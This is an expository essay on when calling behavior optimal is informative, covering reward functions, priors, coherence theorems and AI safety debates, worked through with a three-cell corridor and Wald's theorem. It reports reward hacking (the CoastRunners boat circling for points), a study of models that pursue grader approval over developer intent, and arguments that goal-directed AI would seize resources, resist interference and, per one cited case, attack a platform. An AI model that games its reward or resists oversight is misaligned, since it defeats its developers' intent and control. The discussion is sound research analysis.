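# How any behavior can be described as optimal, and what makes such a description informative

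## What it means to call behavior optimal

A system behaves optimally when no other behavior available to it would do better by some objective. Economists describe shoppers this way, as psychologists do perception, and AI researchers do the same whenever they say that a trained system pursues a goal. Someone who can freely choose the objective, the system's beliefs, and how badly it reasons can describe nearly any behavior as optimal, so a reader learns very little about the system from the description. The description becomes informative when something limits those choices, such as a reward function fixed in advance or a test in a situation that nobody had examined yet.

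OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. It is natural to say that the agent is maximizing its score, but to test that claim we would need to know what observation would show it to be false.

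That depends on what the comment means. If it means that no other way of playing scores higher, a single better run would refute it, perhaps in another lagoon or with a tighter circle. OpenAI compared the agent with human players and with finishing the course normally, which doesn't rule out a better run. DeepMind (2020) wrote of the same boat that the points "changed the optimal policy to going in circles". That may well be true, but a 20 percent lead doesn't establish it. If the comment means that training pushed the agent toward higher scores, it describes the training procedure, and nothing the boat does could refute it. If it means that the agent pursues the score and would play differently if the scoring changed, testing it requires changing the scoring. An agent that had only learned to circle in that lagoon would, without further training, keep circling after the targets stopped giving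 points.

Language models can also behave identically while pursuing different goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) considers one model that pursues a favorable judgment from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and another that pursues what its developers intended. The two behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell such models apart, the researchers gave two copies of one model opposite beliefs about the grader and measured how much the behavior changed with the belief. The paper also points out that a model can reliably take highly rewarded actions without representing reward at all, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model is pursuing.

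### A corridor with three cells

A small example makes the terms exact. A corridor has cells 1, 2 and 3, from left to right. At each step a system standing in one of them goes left or right. If it goes left from cell 1 or right from cell 3 it walks into the end wall and stays where it is. On arriving in a cell it collects whatever reward that cell pays, and staying put at a wall counts as arriving again. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9, so a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + …

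This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (left and right), the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor. In the corridor, every probability is 0 or 1. On an icy floor, going right might leave the system in place one time in ten, which would make it a different MDP with the same states and actions.

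A policy is a rule that specifies which action the system takes in each situation, either with certainty or with given probabilities. For example, a policy might have the system go right from cell 2 with probability 0.7. There are infinitely many policies that involve chance, but with two actions in each of three cells, there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies without it. Each of these has a three-letter name that lists its actions in cells 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The table shows what each one does and the total discounted reward it receives from each starting cell when the reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 in the other cells.

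| Policy | What the system does | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | Goes to cell 1 and stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLR | Stays at either wall; goes from 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| LRL | Stays in 1; otherwise alternates between 2 and 3 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| LRR | Stays at either wall; goes from 2 to 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| RLL | Ends up alternating between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
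| RLR | Stays in 3; otherwise alternates between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| RRL | Ends up alternating between 2 and 3 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| RRR | Goes to cell 3 and stays | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A system that stands at the right-hand wall forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An optimal policy earns the highest total from every starting cell, and under this reward function only RRR does so. LRR earns as much as RRR from cells 2 and 3 but nothing from cell 1, where the system keeps walking into the left-hand wall.

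### Utilities, priors and rationalizations

Rewards are assigned at each step, but decision theorists more often start from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or whole history. In the corridor, a utility function could assign 1 to every history that visits all three cells and 0 to every other. No fixed reward per cell adds up to those values, so utilities over histories can express objectives that the corridor's rewards cannot.

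When the state of the world is uncertain, the description also needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible state before any observation. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) illustrates the prior's importance with a blood test that detects 99.5 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. For a 30-year-old man with a prior probability of lung cancer of 0.5 percent, a positive result raises the probability to 33 percent. For a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior of one in three, the same result raises it to 98 percent.

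The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Suppose a doctor assigns a utility of 100 to leaving a healthy patient alone, 90 to treating a healthy patient, 60 to treating a sick one and 0 to leaving a sick one alone. The 30-year-old has only a cough, which raises his probability of cancer from 0.5 to 2 percent on Bowers and Davis's figures. Treating him has an expected utility of 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.4. Leaving him alone has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 = 98, so the doctor should leave him alone.

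A doctor who treats every such man could be acting optimally under different numbers, even though she seems to be making a mistake. If needless treatment has a utility of 99.5 instead of 90, treating has an expected utility of 98.7, compared with 98 for not treating. Or she may have the original utilities but believe that 5 percent of men that age have lung cancer. If coughs are as common among the sick and the healthy as before, a cough then raises the probability to about 18 percent, and the expected utilities are roughly 85 for treating and 82 for not treating. Each of these is a rationalization of her behavior, meaning a utility function, a prior, or both together, under which the behavior is optimal. In the first case she thinks treatment is nearly harmless, and in the second she thinks lung cancer is more common. An observer who only sees her treat coughing men cannot tell which is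 true. More generally, every policy is optimal for some reward function, and it is nearly as easy to find a prior that fits.

### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper identified the empirical content of a theory with what it prohibits. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) aims to quantify this content. The simplest measure is the share of possible behaviors that a claim rules out. A claim that rules out none has no empirical content, however well it fits the data. Einsiedler's objection to judging theories by fit is that a theory can match the data either because its predictions are precise and right or because it excludes very little.

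The claim that the system in the corridor is optimal for a reward of 1 in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere rules out seven of the eight policies, because only RRR fits. The looser claim that it is optimal for a reward in exactly one unspecified cell rules out four. LLL fits if the reward is in cell 1, and RRR fits if it is in cell 3. If the reward is in cell 2, both RLL and RRL fit, because the system cannot stay in the middle cell and can step out on either side before coming back. The claim that the system is optimal for some reward function rules out no policies.

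These shares depend on what the observer can see. Someone who sees the system only when it starts from cell 2 cannot distinguish LRR from RRR, since both go to cell 3 and stay there. The eight policies produce only four different paths from cell 2, and the four policies that fit the one-rewarded-cell claim produce all of them. The claim therefore rules out half of the policies but none of the paths this observer could see.

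Surprisal theory in psycholinguistics is an example of a claim without content. It holds that the effort of reading a word increases linearly with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. Cotterell (2026) shows in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that under mild conditions, any pattern of effort can be fit by some language model. This model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is the measured effort. Suppose a sentence has two possible continuations, which take the reader 0 and 1.1 units of effort. The model gives them probabilities of about 3/4 and 1/4, so their surprisals are 0.29 and 1.39 (in natural logarithms). The surprisals differ by 1.1, as the efforts do. The same method would have produced an equally good fit if the reader had found the other continuation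 hard.

Cotterell grants that no proponent of the theory meant that any language model would do, but he complains that researchers have stopped specifying which one they mean. For two decades they mostly took it to be the model that best describes a large body of text. This made the theory testable, because better models of text should then predict reading times better. They do up to a point, but Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that beyond a certain size, larger models predict reading times worse. Cotterell would make the theory testable again by deriving the language model from facts about the reader, such as the limits of working memory, that researchers can establish without the reading times. He compares the problem to the one with "survival of the fittest". If fitness is defined as reproductive success, the slogan means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. The philosophers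 Mills and Beatty proposed in 1979 that fitness is instead a propensity to reproduce, grounded in an organism's body and behavior in a given environment, so fitter organisms could turn out to leave fewer offspring.

### Finding the problem after the solution

Claims of optimality about minds usually belong to what the vision scientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), called the computational level. An account at this level states what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, but leaves open the procedure and the hardware. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition because addition follows rules that shoppers find fitting: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, splitting them into piles does not affect it either, and returning an item for a refund brings the total back to zero. Shagrir (2010),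 in *Marr on computational-level theories*, stresses that the "why" part explains why the computed function suits the task. The four rules do not quite single out addition, although Marr held that they do. A register that cubed every price, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four but charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. A further rule is needed to exclude it, for instance that two identical items cost twice as much as one.

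Marr hoped that separating the levels would let researchers state that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense", but the phrase is risky because it leaves the sense open. Marr derived the function from the shoppers' rules, but an analyst can also start with the behavior and look for a problem that it solves. Bowers and Davis accuse much of Bayesian psychology, which models the mind as combining priors with evidence in the best possible way, of doing this. They argue that modelers adjust priors, utilities and likelihoods (how probable each observation is under each hypothesis) until the data look near-optimal, and would have reached the same verdict with a different model if the data had come out otherwise. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misdescribed why and how researchers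 use these models, and had not tested the framework against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that another set of priors and likelihoods would quite likely fit the data just as well. Their accusation is much stronger against a model whose author tuned the prior to the behavior in question than against one whose author measured the prior separately.

An AI system's training objective is part of how the system came to be, but its behavior may stop serving that objective, as with the boat that keeps circling after its targets stop giving reward. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people tend to think they know what problem a language model solves because they specified its reward or loss function.

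### Existence, uniqueness and prediction

An observer sees the corridor system start in cell 2, go to cell 3 and stay there. A rationalization exists, because a reward of 1 in cell 3 makes this path optimal. Since every policy has a rationalization, the existence of one does not distinguish this system from any other.

The rationalization is not unique. A reward of 1 in cell 2 and 2 in cell 3 also makes RRR the optimal policy. The two sets of rewards would lead to different behavior if someone built a wall between cells 2 and 3 and put the system on the left of it. With a reward in cell 3 alone, the system would have no reason to prefer either remaining cell, but with the graded rewards it would go to cell 2 and stay there.

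A rationalization can fit all the observed behavior without predicting anything new. The observer has never seen the system in cell 1. A reward in cell 3 implies that the system will go right from cell 1, so if it turns out to follow LRR, the ascribed reward was wrong. Another reward function gives 1 for each move the observer has already seen, 1 for either move in cell 1, and 0 for any other move. It fits the observed path equally well, but it makes going left and going right in cell 1 both worth 10, so it is consistent with whatever the system does there.

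## A utility function can be built for any behavior

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. The proof uses a reward that is the same at every step, say 1. In the corridor, every policy then has a return of 10 from every cell, so all policies are optimal, including LRL, which moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The same proof works in any MDP that never ends. If a run can end, a reward of 0 at every step works instead, since a reward of 1 would favor longer runs.

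A constant reward fits LRL no better than it fits the other seven policies. A reward that singles out LRL is 1 whenever the system does what LRL would do in its current cell, and 0 otherwise. LRL gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, and no policy can get more because no step's reward exceeds 1. A system that departs from LRL gets 0 for that step and at most 10 from the next step on, which is discounted to 9 because it comes a step later. LRL is therefore the only optimal policy.

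In general, any policy π that does not involve chance is the only optimal policy for some reward function. Let the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s be 1 if a = π(s) and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ, π earns 1/(1 − γ) from every state. A policy that chooses a different action in some state earns at most γ/(1 − γ) from that state, which is exactly 1 less. This holds for all eight corridor policies, each with its own reward function, so requiring a reward function to have only one optimal policy rules out none of them.

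### Chance, exits and memory

Policies that involve chance are a partial exception, because a reward function can make such a policy optimal but can't make it the only optimal policy. Suppose a system in cell 2 goes right with probability 0.7 and left otherwise. If one move were better, the system would gain by always making it, so the policy can be optimal only if the moves are equally good. A reward of 1 for every action the policy sometimes takes makes it optimal, but always going right and always going left from cell 2 are then optimal too.

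The construction can also fail where a run can end. Suppose the corridor's right-hand wall is replaced with an exit, so that RRR leaves from cell 3, and each move to the right earns a reward of 1. Starting in cell 3, RRR collects 1 as it leaves and nothing afterward. A system that turns left in cell 3 and right in cell 2 alternates between rewards of 0 and 1, which add up to 0.9 + 0.729 + … ≈ 4.74. It does better by breaking the rule every other step because it stays in the corridor and keeps collecting rewards for following the rule on the other steps. Giving a penalty of 1 for each departure from the rule and no reward for compliance fixes this. RRR then earns 0, and every other policy loses something.

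Some behavior depends on more than the current cell. A system might patrol the corridor from wall to wall, visiting cells 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and so on. In cell 2 it goes right if it came from cell 1 and left if it came from cell 3, so none of the three-letter names describes it. A reward that depends on the cell and the action can make the patrol optimal, but only by making both moves from cell 2 equally good. RLL and RRL, which end up pacing back and forth in one half of the corridor, are then optimal too.

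A utility over histories can single out the patrol. A history is the full record of the cells visited and the actions taken so far. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the patrol would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The patrol gets 1 at every step, and the earlier arithmetic shows that any departure lowers the total by at least 1. A simpler utility assigns 1 to every complete history the patrol could produce and 0 to the rest. Both constructions work for any behavior that doesn't involve chance.

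### The twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the history-based construction against a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. That reasoning starts from the fact that people with circular preferences can be led to lose money. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit, will trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. They end up with an apple again and three cents less.

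Coherence arguments extend this thought to choices under uncertainty. They often rely on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. By the theorem, a person chooses as though maximizing the expected value of some utility function if they can compare any two lotteries, never rank lotteries in a circle, and satisfy two further conditions on how preferences respond to changes in the probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI for decades, argued that strong enough optimization would remove any incoherence that humans could spot in a system, so a very capable system should look to them like a maximizer of expected utility. Many who accept this also think that such maximizers are dangerous, because nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist interference.

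Shah objected that any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it in fact makes. An agent that always picks the option labeled "A" also maximizes some utility function. Even if a random number generator drives a robot's motors and the robot breaks down after an hour, its behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment. Nobody can trick these systems out of anything, yet none of them has a goal in the ordinary sense. Since the description fits both dangerous systems and the twitching robot, it can't imply that a system is dangerous.

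Several readers answered that a robot devoted to twitching might be dangerous, since it would have reason to keep itself running and might seize resources to do so. That depends on which utility function they attribute to it. One commenter supplied a function that assigns utility to twitching at every step, but only a third as much as at the step before. A twitch now is then worth twice as much as all later twitches together, so the robot never has reason to give one up to protect the others. The behavior doesn't determine which of these functions the robot has, if it has any.

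Shah also explained how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes preferences simpler to describe. With ten outcomes, a full record of someone's choices between pairs has 45 entries. If the choices never run in a circle, a ranking of the ten outcomes can replace the record. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten outcomes, so no one could list the choices between them, but under the theorem's conditions ten numbers are enough to reproduce every choice. The ten numbers can be anything. In a world without chance, the conditions only rule out circular preferences, so an observer who sees a single history can always meet them by ranking that history on top.

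*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to adopt a strategy dominated by another available one. According to the essay, no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is not enough on its own, because it describes agents that meet its conditions and does not show what happens to those that don't. Shah's objection would hold even if such a theorem existed.

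### How finely to describe an outcome

Philosophers had run into the same difficulty earlier. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes a man called Maurice, who chooses visiting Rome over climbing in the Alps because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the Alps over staying home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying home after turning down the Alps. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and he ranks them consistently, from best to worst, as staying home after turning down Rome, visiting Rome, climbing in the Alps, and staying home after turning down the Alps.

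James Dreier made the point generally in *Rational Preference* (1996). Suppose a woman chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. The Y she turned down need not be the same outcome as the Y she accepted, since it came at a different time and with a different alternative. If she may distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, no choices could prove her preferences circular. Dreier's remedy is to ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions and to call them inconsistent if they weren't. This gives the ban on circular preferences some content again, but it relies on evidence beyond the choices themselves. Shah later read Dreier's paper and wrote that it contained basically all of the technical content of his own essay.

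Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, and the day of the week usually isn't. The choices alone don't determine which differences count, so someone has to decide. For AI, a commenter on a later essay proposed replacing that judgment with a rule that two courses of events are the same outcome if no process shaping the system would treat them differently. Two random sequences of twitches then count as one outcome, so no utility function can favor the one the robot happened to produce. This defeats the twitching construction, but it relies on a factual premise about which differences affect the processes that shape AI systems.

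In that later essay, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo sided broadly with Shah and considered the opposite policy of allowing preferences only over momentary states of the world. Under this policy, a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco counts as incoherent. But so does someone with a sensible aim, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. No single moment would show whether they had succeeded, because records of earlier readers can vanish or be false. Ngo has since added that he doubts the usefulness of his two definitions, though he stands by the thrust of the essay. The book example doesn't depend on those definitions, and it makes a ban on caring about history hard to defend as a condition of rationality.

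### What paying by cell excludes

In the corridor, we can count exactly how many policies a coarser description rules out. Suppose the reward depends only on the cell in which the system arrives, as it did when the reward was 1 for cell 3 and 0 for the others. V(1) is the value of arriving in cell 1, which is the reward there plus 0.9 times the best total the system can get afterward. We define V(2) and V(3) in the same way.

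Suppose LRL is optimal. It stays in cell 1 when it could go to cell 2, so V(1) ≥ V(2). From cell 2 it goes to cell 3 when it could go to cell 1, so V(3) ≥ V(1). From cell 3 it goes to cell 2 when it could stay, so V(2) ≥ V(3). Together these give V(3) ≥ V(1) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(3), so all three values are equal. If each is v, the reward in every cell must be v − 0.9v = 0.1v. RLR is the mirror image of LRL, so the same argument gives V(3) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1) ≥ V(3), and the reward must again be constant. Neither policy is therefore optimal for any non-constant reward on cells.

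Each of the other six policies is the only optimal one for some choice of rewards in cells 1, 2 and 3. The table lists such rewards for each policy and shows whether a reward in a single goal cell would make it optimal. The last column shows how often the policy is optimal if we draw the three rewards independently and at random between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Cell rewards that single it out | Optimal for a single goal cell? | Share of random cell rewards |
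|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, cell 1 | 19/60 |
| LLR | 1, 0, 0.95 | No | 1/60 |
| LRL | None | No | 0 |
| LRR | 0.95, 0, 1 | No | 1/60 |
| RLL | 0.5, 1, 0 | Yes, cell 2 | 10/60 |
| RLR | None | No | 0 |
| RRL | 0, 1, 0.5 | Yes, cell 2 | 10/60 |
| RRR | 0, 0, 1 | Yes, cell 3 | 19/60 |

LLR and LRR need nearly equal rewards at the two walls. With rewards of 1 in cell 1 and 0.95 in cell 3, a system in cell 3 can stay there for a total of 9.5. If it walks to cell 1 instead, it gets no reward on arriving in cell 2, and the total of 10 from cell 1 is worth only 9 after a step's delay, so it stays. If cell 3 gave 0.85, staying would be worth 8.5 and the system would walk to cell 1.

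Eight policies pass if the reward may depend on actions, six if it depends only on cells, and, as before, four if only one cell gives a reward. The two that fail when the reward depends only on cells are hard to identify, because no single run shows all three of the choices that make up the circle. A system that follows LRL stays in cell 1 forever if it starts there and never enters cell 1 if it starts anywhere else, so an observer has to start it in cell 1 and, separately, in cell 2 or 3. Shah similarly acknowledged in a later comment that the claim that a system maximizes expected utility is no longer empty if an observer knows what the system would have done in situations that never came up. He maintained that even then, the claim does not imply that AI is dangerous without assumptions about the world or about the kind of utility function.

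The last column of the table weighs policies by probability instead of excluding them, and four policies account for 58 of every 60 draws. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has proved general theorems of this kind. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the system gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, then optimal policies tend to steer toward parts of the future that leave more final states within reach. Turner grants that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but his theorems show that this isn't true of most. What counts as "most" depends on how the rewards are drawn. In the corridor, if we draw a separate reward for each move from each cell, LRL and RLR regain a positive share, because the rewards that make each one uniquely optimal can vary slightly without changing which policy is best.

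### Caring only about how things end

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth (2024) lets utility depend only on the state at the end of a process, because he is interested in systems that plan far ahead. One of his examples is a game with a whole number between 0 and 99. On each of ten turns, the player may add 2, subtract 1, double the number (which has no effect unless it is a multiple of 5), or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Only the final number counts. From 23, the player can reach 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the highest of the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 on turn 6, whatever the final numbers are worth. If a system acts on estimates that violate this equality, it doesn't maximize any utility function over final numbers.

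Wentworth extends this to systems whose estimates we can't observe. Suppose a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. The three foods must then have equal value at the next step. This is the same circle that excluded LRL, and enough such circles force every outcome to have the same value. A system that is indifferent to every outcome would still pass, so he considers a stricter rule that requires systems to choose at random between tied options.

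The two rules give very different results in the corridor. Suppose the system takes ten steps and is rewarded only for the cell in which it finishes. If any choice between tied actions is allowed, the same six policies pass as before. RLL, for instance, is optimal if finishing in cell 1 or cell 2 is worth 1 and finishing in cell 3 is worth 0. Under the stricter rule, none of the eight policies passes. If cell 3 is the best place to finish, a system there with two steps left can stay put twice or step out and come back, and it finishes in cell 3 either way. The stricter rule requires it to choose between these at random, which none of the eight policies does. The same argument applies to cell 1, and if cell 2 is best, a system there can step out to either side and return.

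Wentworth's theorem applies to systems with utility over final outcomes, and he doesn't claim that every system is like that. If a system can also collect rewards along the way, the constraint disappears. Any table of values can then be justified by setting the reward at each step to the value of the current state minus the value of the next one. A commenter on his essay added that many systems fall between long-range planners and rocks. For example, a man who wants to get out of debt and to act honorably throughout cares about both the outcome and how he reaches it.

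Another commenter noticed that the result also depends on the environment. Suppose that no state can be reached in more than one way, as in a family tree where each person has a single parent. Then the constraints that different choices place on the values never conflict, so every policy passes. Language models write in such an environment, because each token (a word or piece of a word) extends the text, and a given text can be reached in only one way. For a model that always picks its most probable next token, the utility of a finished text can be minus the number of tokens that differ from what the model would have picked at that point. The model's own output scores 0 and anything else scores less. This utility can be computed from the final outcome alone, as Wentworth requires, because a finished text is a complete record of how it was produced. LRL and RLR also pass again if the corridor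 system keeps a logbook whose contents count as part of the final state.

### Where an interest in outcomes might come from

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's essay and agreed with its main claim, but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On her reading, Yudkowsky meant that a system with goals must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such systems. This reverses the inference and does not affect Shah's argument, because it assumes the goals that coherence was supposed to establish. Kosoy agreed that the description is vacuous without further constraints, and thought it was more informative if rewards had to depend on the state of the world. Basing rewards on the cell is a constraint of that sort, and under it six of the eight policies can still be optimal.

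She also disagreed with Shah about what to build. She argued that powerful systems with goals are probably necessary to defend against other such systems, so researchers should look for better assumptions about goals instead of trying to do without them. No theorem about utility functions could confirm this prediction, because it concerns technology and competition. Shah replied that he no longer held the view she was criticizing, if he ever had, and that he had come to expect reinforcement learning to produce systems with goals. He wrote that his essay showed only that the case for AI risk rests on intuitions and not on provable theorems.

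Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies to Shah that even if coherence leaves every behavior possible, it may still make some behaviors much more likely than others. A system also isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalize its behavior. The behavior has to fit the preferences and beliefs the system actually has. Grace imagines an assistant that signs its owner up for a $5 gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't use the morning classes. A utility function that rewards agreeing to things would fit this behavior. But if the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change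 how it behaves.

Grace's argument needs something inside the system, apart from its behavior, that counts as preferences. She illustrates this with two parked cars. The couple in the first is enjoying the view, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will. A critic replied that Grace never characterizes these inner preferences satisfactorily, and that when she comes closest, in a footnote, she resorts to a tendency to act in certain ways. The example does show that inner differences can matter, but it uses people, who clearly have wishes. Whether a particular AI system has anything comparable depends on that system.

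Even when a system is under pressure to become coherent, where that pressure leads depends on how the system repairs itself. Suppose that a corridor system follows LRL because it compares cells in pairs and the comparisons run in a circle. Changing its choice in cell 1 produces RRL, in cell 2 LLL, and in cell 3 LRR. All three are coherent if rewards depend on cells, but they take the system to different places, and LRR is not optimal for any single goal cell. Grace guesses that such repairs usually change a system only slightly and make it less wasteful, so it pursues its existing aims more effectively. A system that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than on a desire to ride a dolphin. She considers this plausible but can't say how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and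 they still make inconsistent choices between gambles.

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a comment under Shah's essay, arguing that the pressure toward coherence comes from training. In his view, reinforcement learning that grades a system on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, just as evolution selected against animals that did so. A system could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, he wrote, but training would eliminate such preferences. As evidence he cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report that August. He argued that agents whose desires were an arbitrary tangle of local choices would have been too incoherent to break in.

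Another commenter answered that the case for danger needs to show both that outcomes matter to the system and that a highly competent system of this kind will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the first part can't be skipped, and Yudkowsky's appeal to training is a good way to supply it. But that makes it a claim about how developers train AI and what the training does, which could be false of some systems. Yudkowsky's critic thought it likely to be true of future powerful ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts the reasons for expecting ruthlessly consequence-driven AI into arguments from external competition, internal competition and training, and considers all three directionally valid.

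The critic's counterexample was a pretend stock market in a high school class. The students don't care how much fake money they make, and they enjoy making prices match their favorite numbers, so the market is full of obvious opportunities for profit that no one takes. Someone objected that these students would soon go broke and that anyone who traded sensibly would come to dominate the market. The objection is right about markets in which some participants want the money, but it doesn't apply to a class in which nobody does. The dispute is about whether advanced AI systems will be like the students or like the traders.

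Yudkowsky's premise also has to be limited to grading that rewards reaching a destination. Training led the CoastRunners boat to go in circles because the game gave points for each target it hit along the way. When the grade does depend on the destination, training can remove circular behavior without determining what the system prefers. Suppose that someone trains the corridor system from every starting cell until it reliably ends up in cell 3 as fast as possible. Of the eight policies, only RRR does this. A system that values being in cell 3 follows RRR, and so does a system that values histories in which it always goes right. Training has eliminated only the preferences over histories that reduced the system's reward.

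## A prior can be built for any undominated behavior

In the corridor, the system always knows where it is and what each move will do, so an observer can rationalize its behavior only by adjusting the rewards. If the system is uncertain about the world, the observer can also adjust the system's prior. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, even with the utility function fixed, every behavior that no available alternative dominates is optimal under some prior, provided the world has finitely many states. How much this rules out depends on how finely the observer divides the world into states.

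### Four ways to use a lamp

A reward lies in cell 1 or cell 3, and a system in cell 2 can make one trip to look for it. A lamp in cell 2 points toward the reward 80 percent of the time, whichever cell the reward is in. The loss is 1 if the system misses the reward and 0 if it finds it. Statisticians usually work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

A decision rule specifies what the system does for each thing it might observe. Four of these rules don't involve chance. The table lists the risk, or expected loss, of each in both states of the world. The last column shows which prior probabilities of "reward on the left" make the rule optimal.

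| Rule | Risk if the reward is on the left | Risk if the reward is on the right | Optimal for priors from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Do the reverse of the lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

To get the last column, let p be the prior probability that the reward is on the left. Averaged over the two states, the risk is 0.2 for following the lamp, 1 − p for always going left, p for always going right, and 0.8 for reversing the lamp. Following the lamp is optimal for p from 0.2 to 0.8. A system that starts out 90 percent sure of the left should always go left, even though this ignores the lamp. If the lamp points right, the odds in favor of the left drop from 9:1 to 9:4, which still favors the left. Reversing the lamp always has four times the risk of following it, so it is not optimal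 under any prior.

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Following the lamp dominates reversing it. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Always going left is admissible because no other rule has a risk of 0 when the reward is on the left. But it doesn't dominate reversing, which does better when the reward is on the right. Rougier (2017) warns in *Statistical Decision Theory* that replacing an inadmissible rule with an arbitrary admissible one may not be an improvement, even though a better rule exists.

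Most rules that involve chance are dominated. Tossing a coin between always going left and always going right has a risk of 0.5 in both states, so following the lamp dominates it, although both of the rules it mixes are admissible. Following the lamp nine times out of ten and reversing it otherwise has a risk of 0.26 in both states, so always following the lamp dominates that too. Any rule for this problem is defined by two numbers, the probability of going left when the lamp points left and the probability of going left when it points right. On a square with these numbers as its axes, the rules that some prior justifies lie on only two of the four sides. Choosing the reward function freely could make any of these rules optimal, but choosing the prior freely can justify very few of them.

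### Wald's theorem and its proof

A Bayes rule is a decision rule that minimizes expected loss under some prior (not to be confused with Bayes's formula for updating beliefs). Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any rule that isn't a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule has risk no higher in any state. With finitely many states, every admissible (undominated) rule is a Bayes rule. This surprised people who wanted to do statistics without priors. As Rougier explains, they needed another way to choose among rules, and the accepted one was to discard dominated rules. By Wald's theorem, each remaining rule is one that somebody with a suitable prior would have chosen.

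The proof is geometric. If there are k states of the world, a rule's risks in those states are k numbers, which we can plot as a point. For the lamp, k is 2, and the four rules are the points (0.2, 0.2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). A system that tosses a fair coin to choose between two rules has the point halfway between theirs, and biased coins give the other points on the line segment joining them. The points for all rules, including those that use chance, therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This set is called the risk set. For the lamp, it is a four-sided figure with the four rules at its corners.

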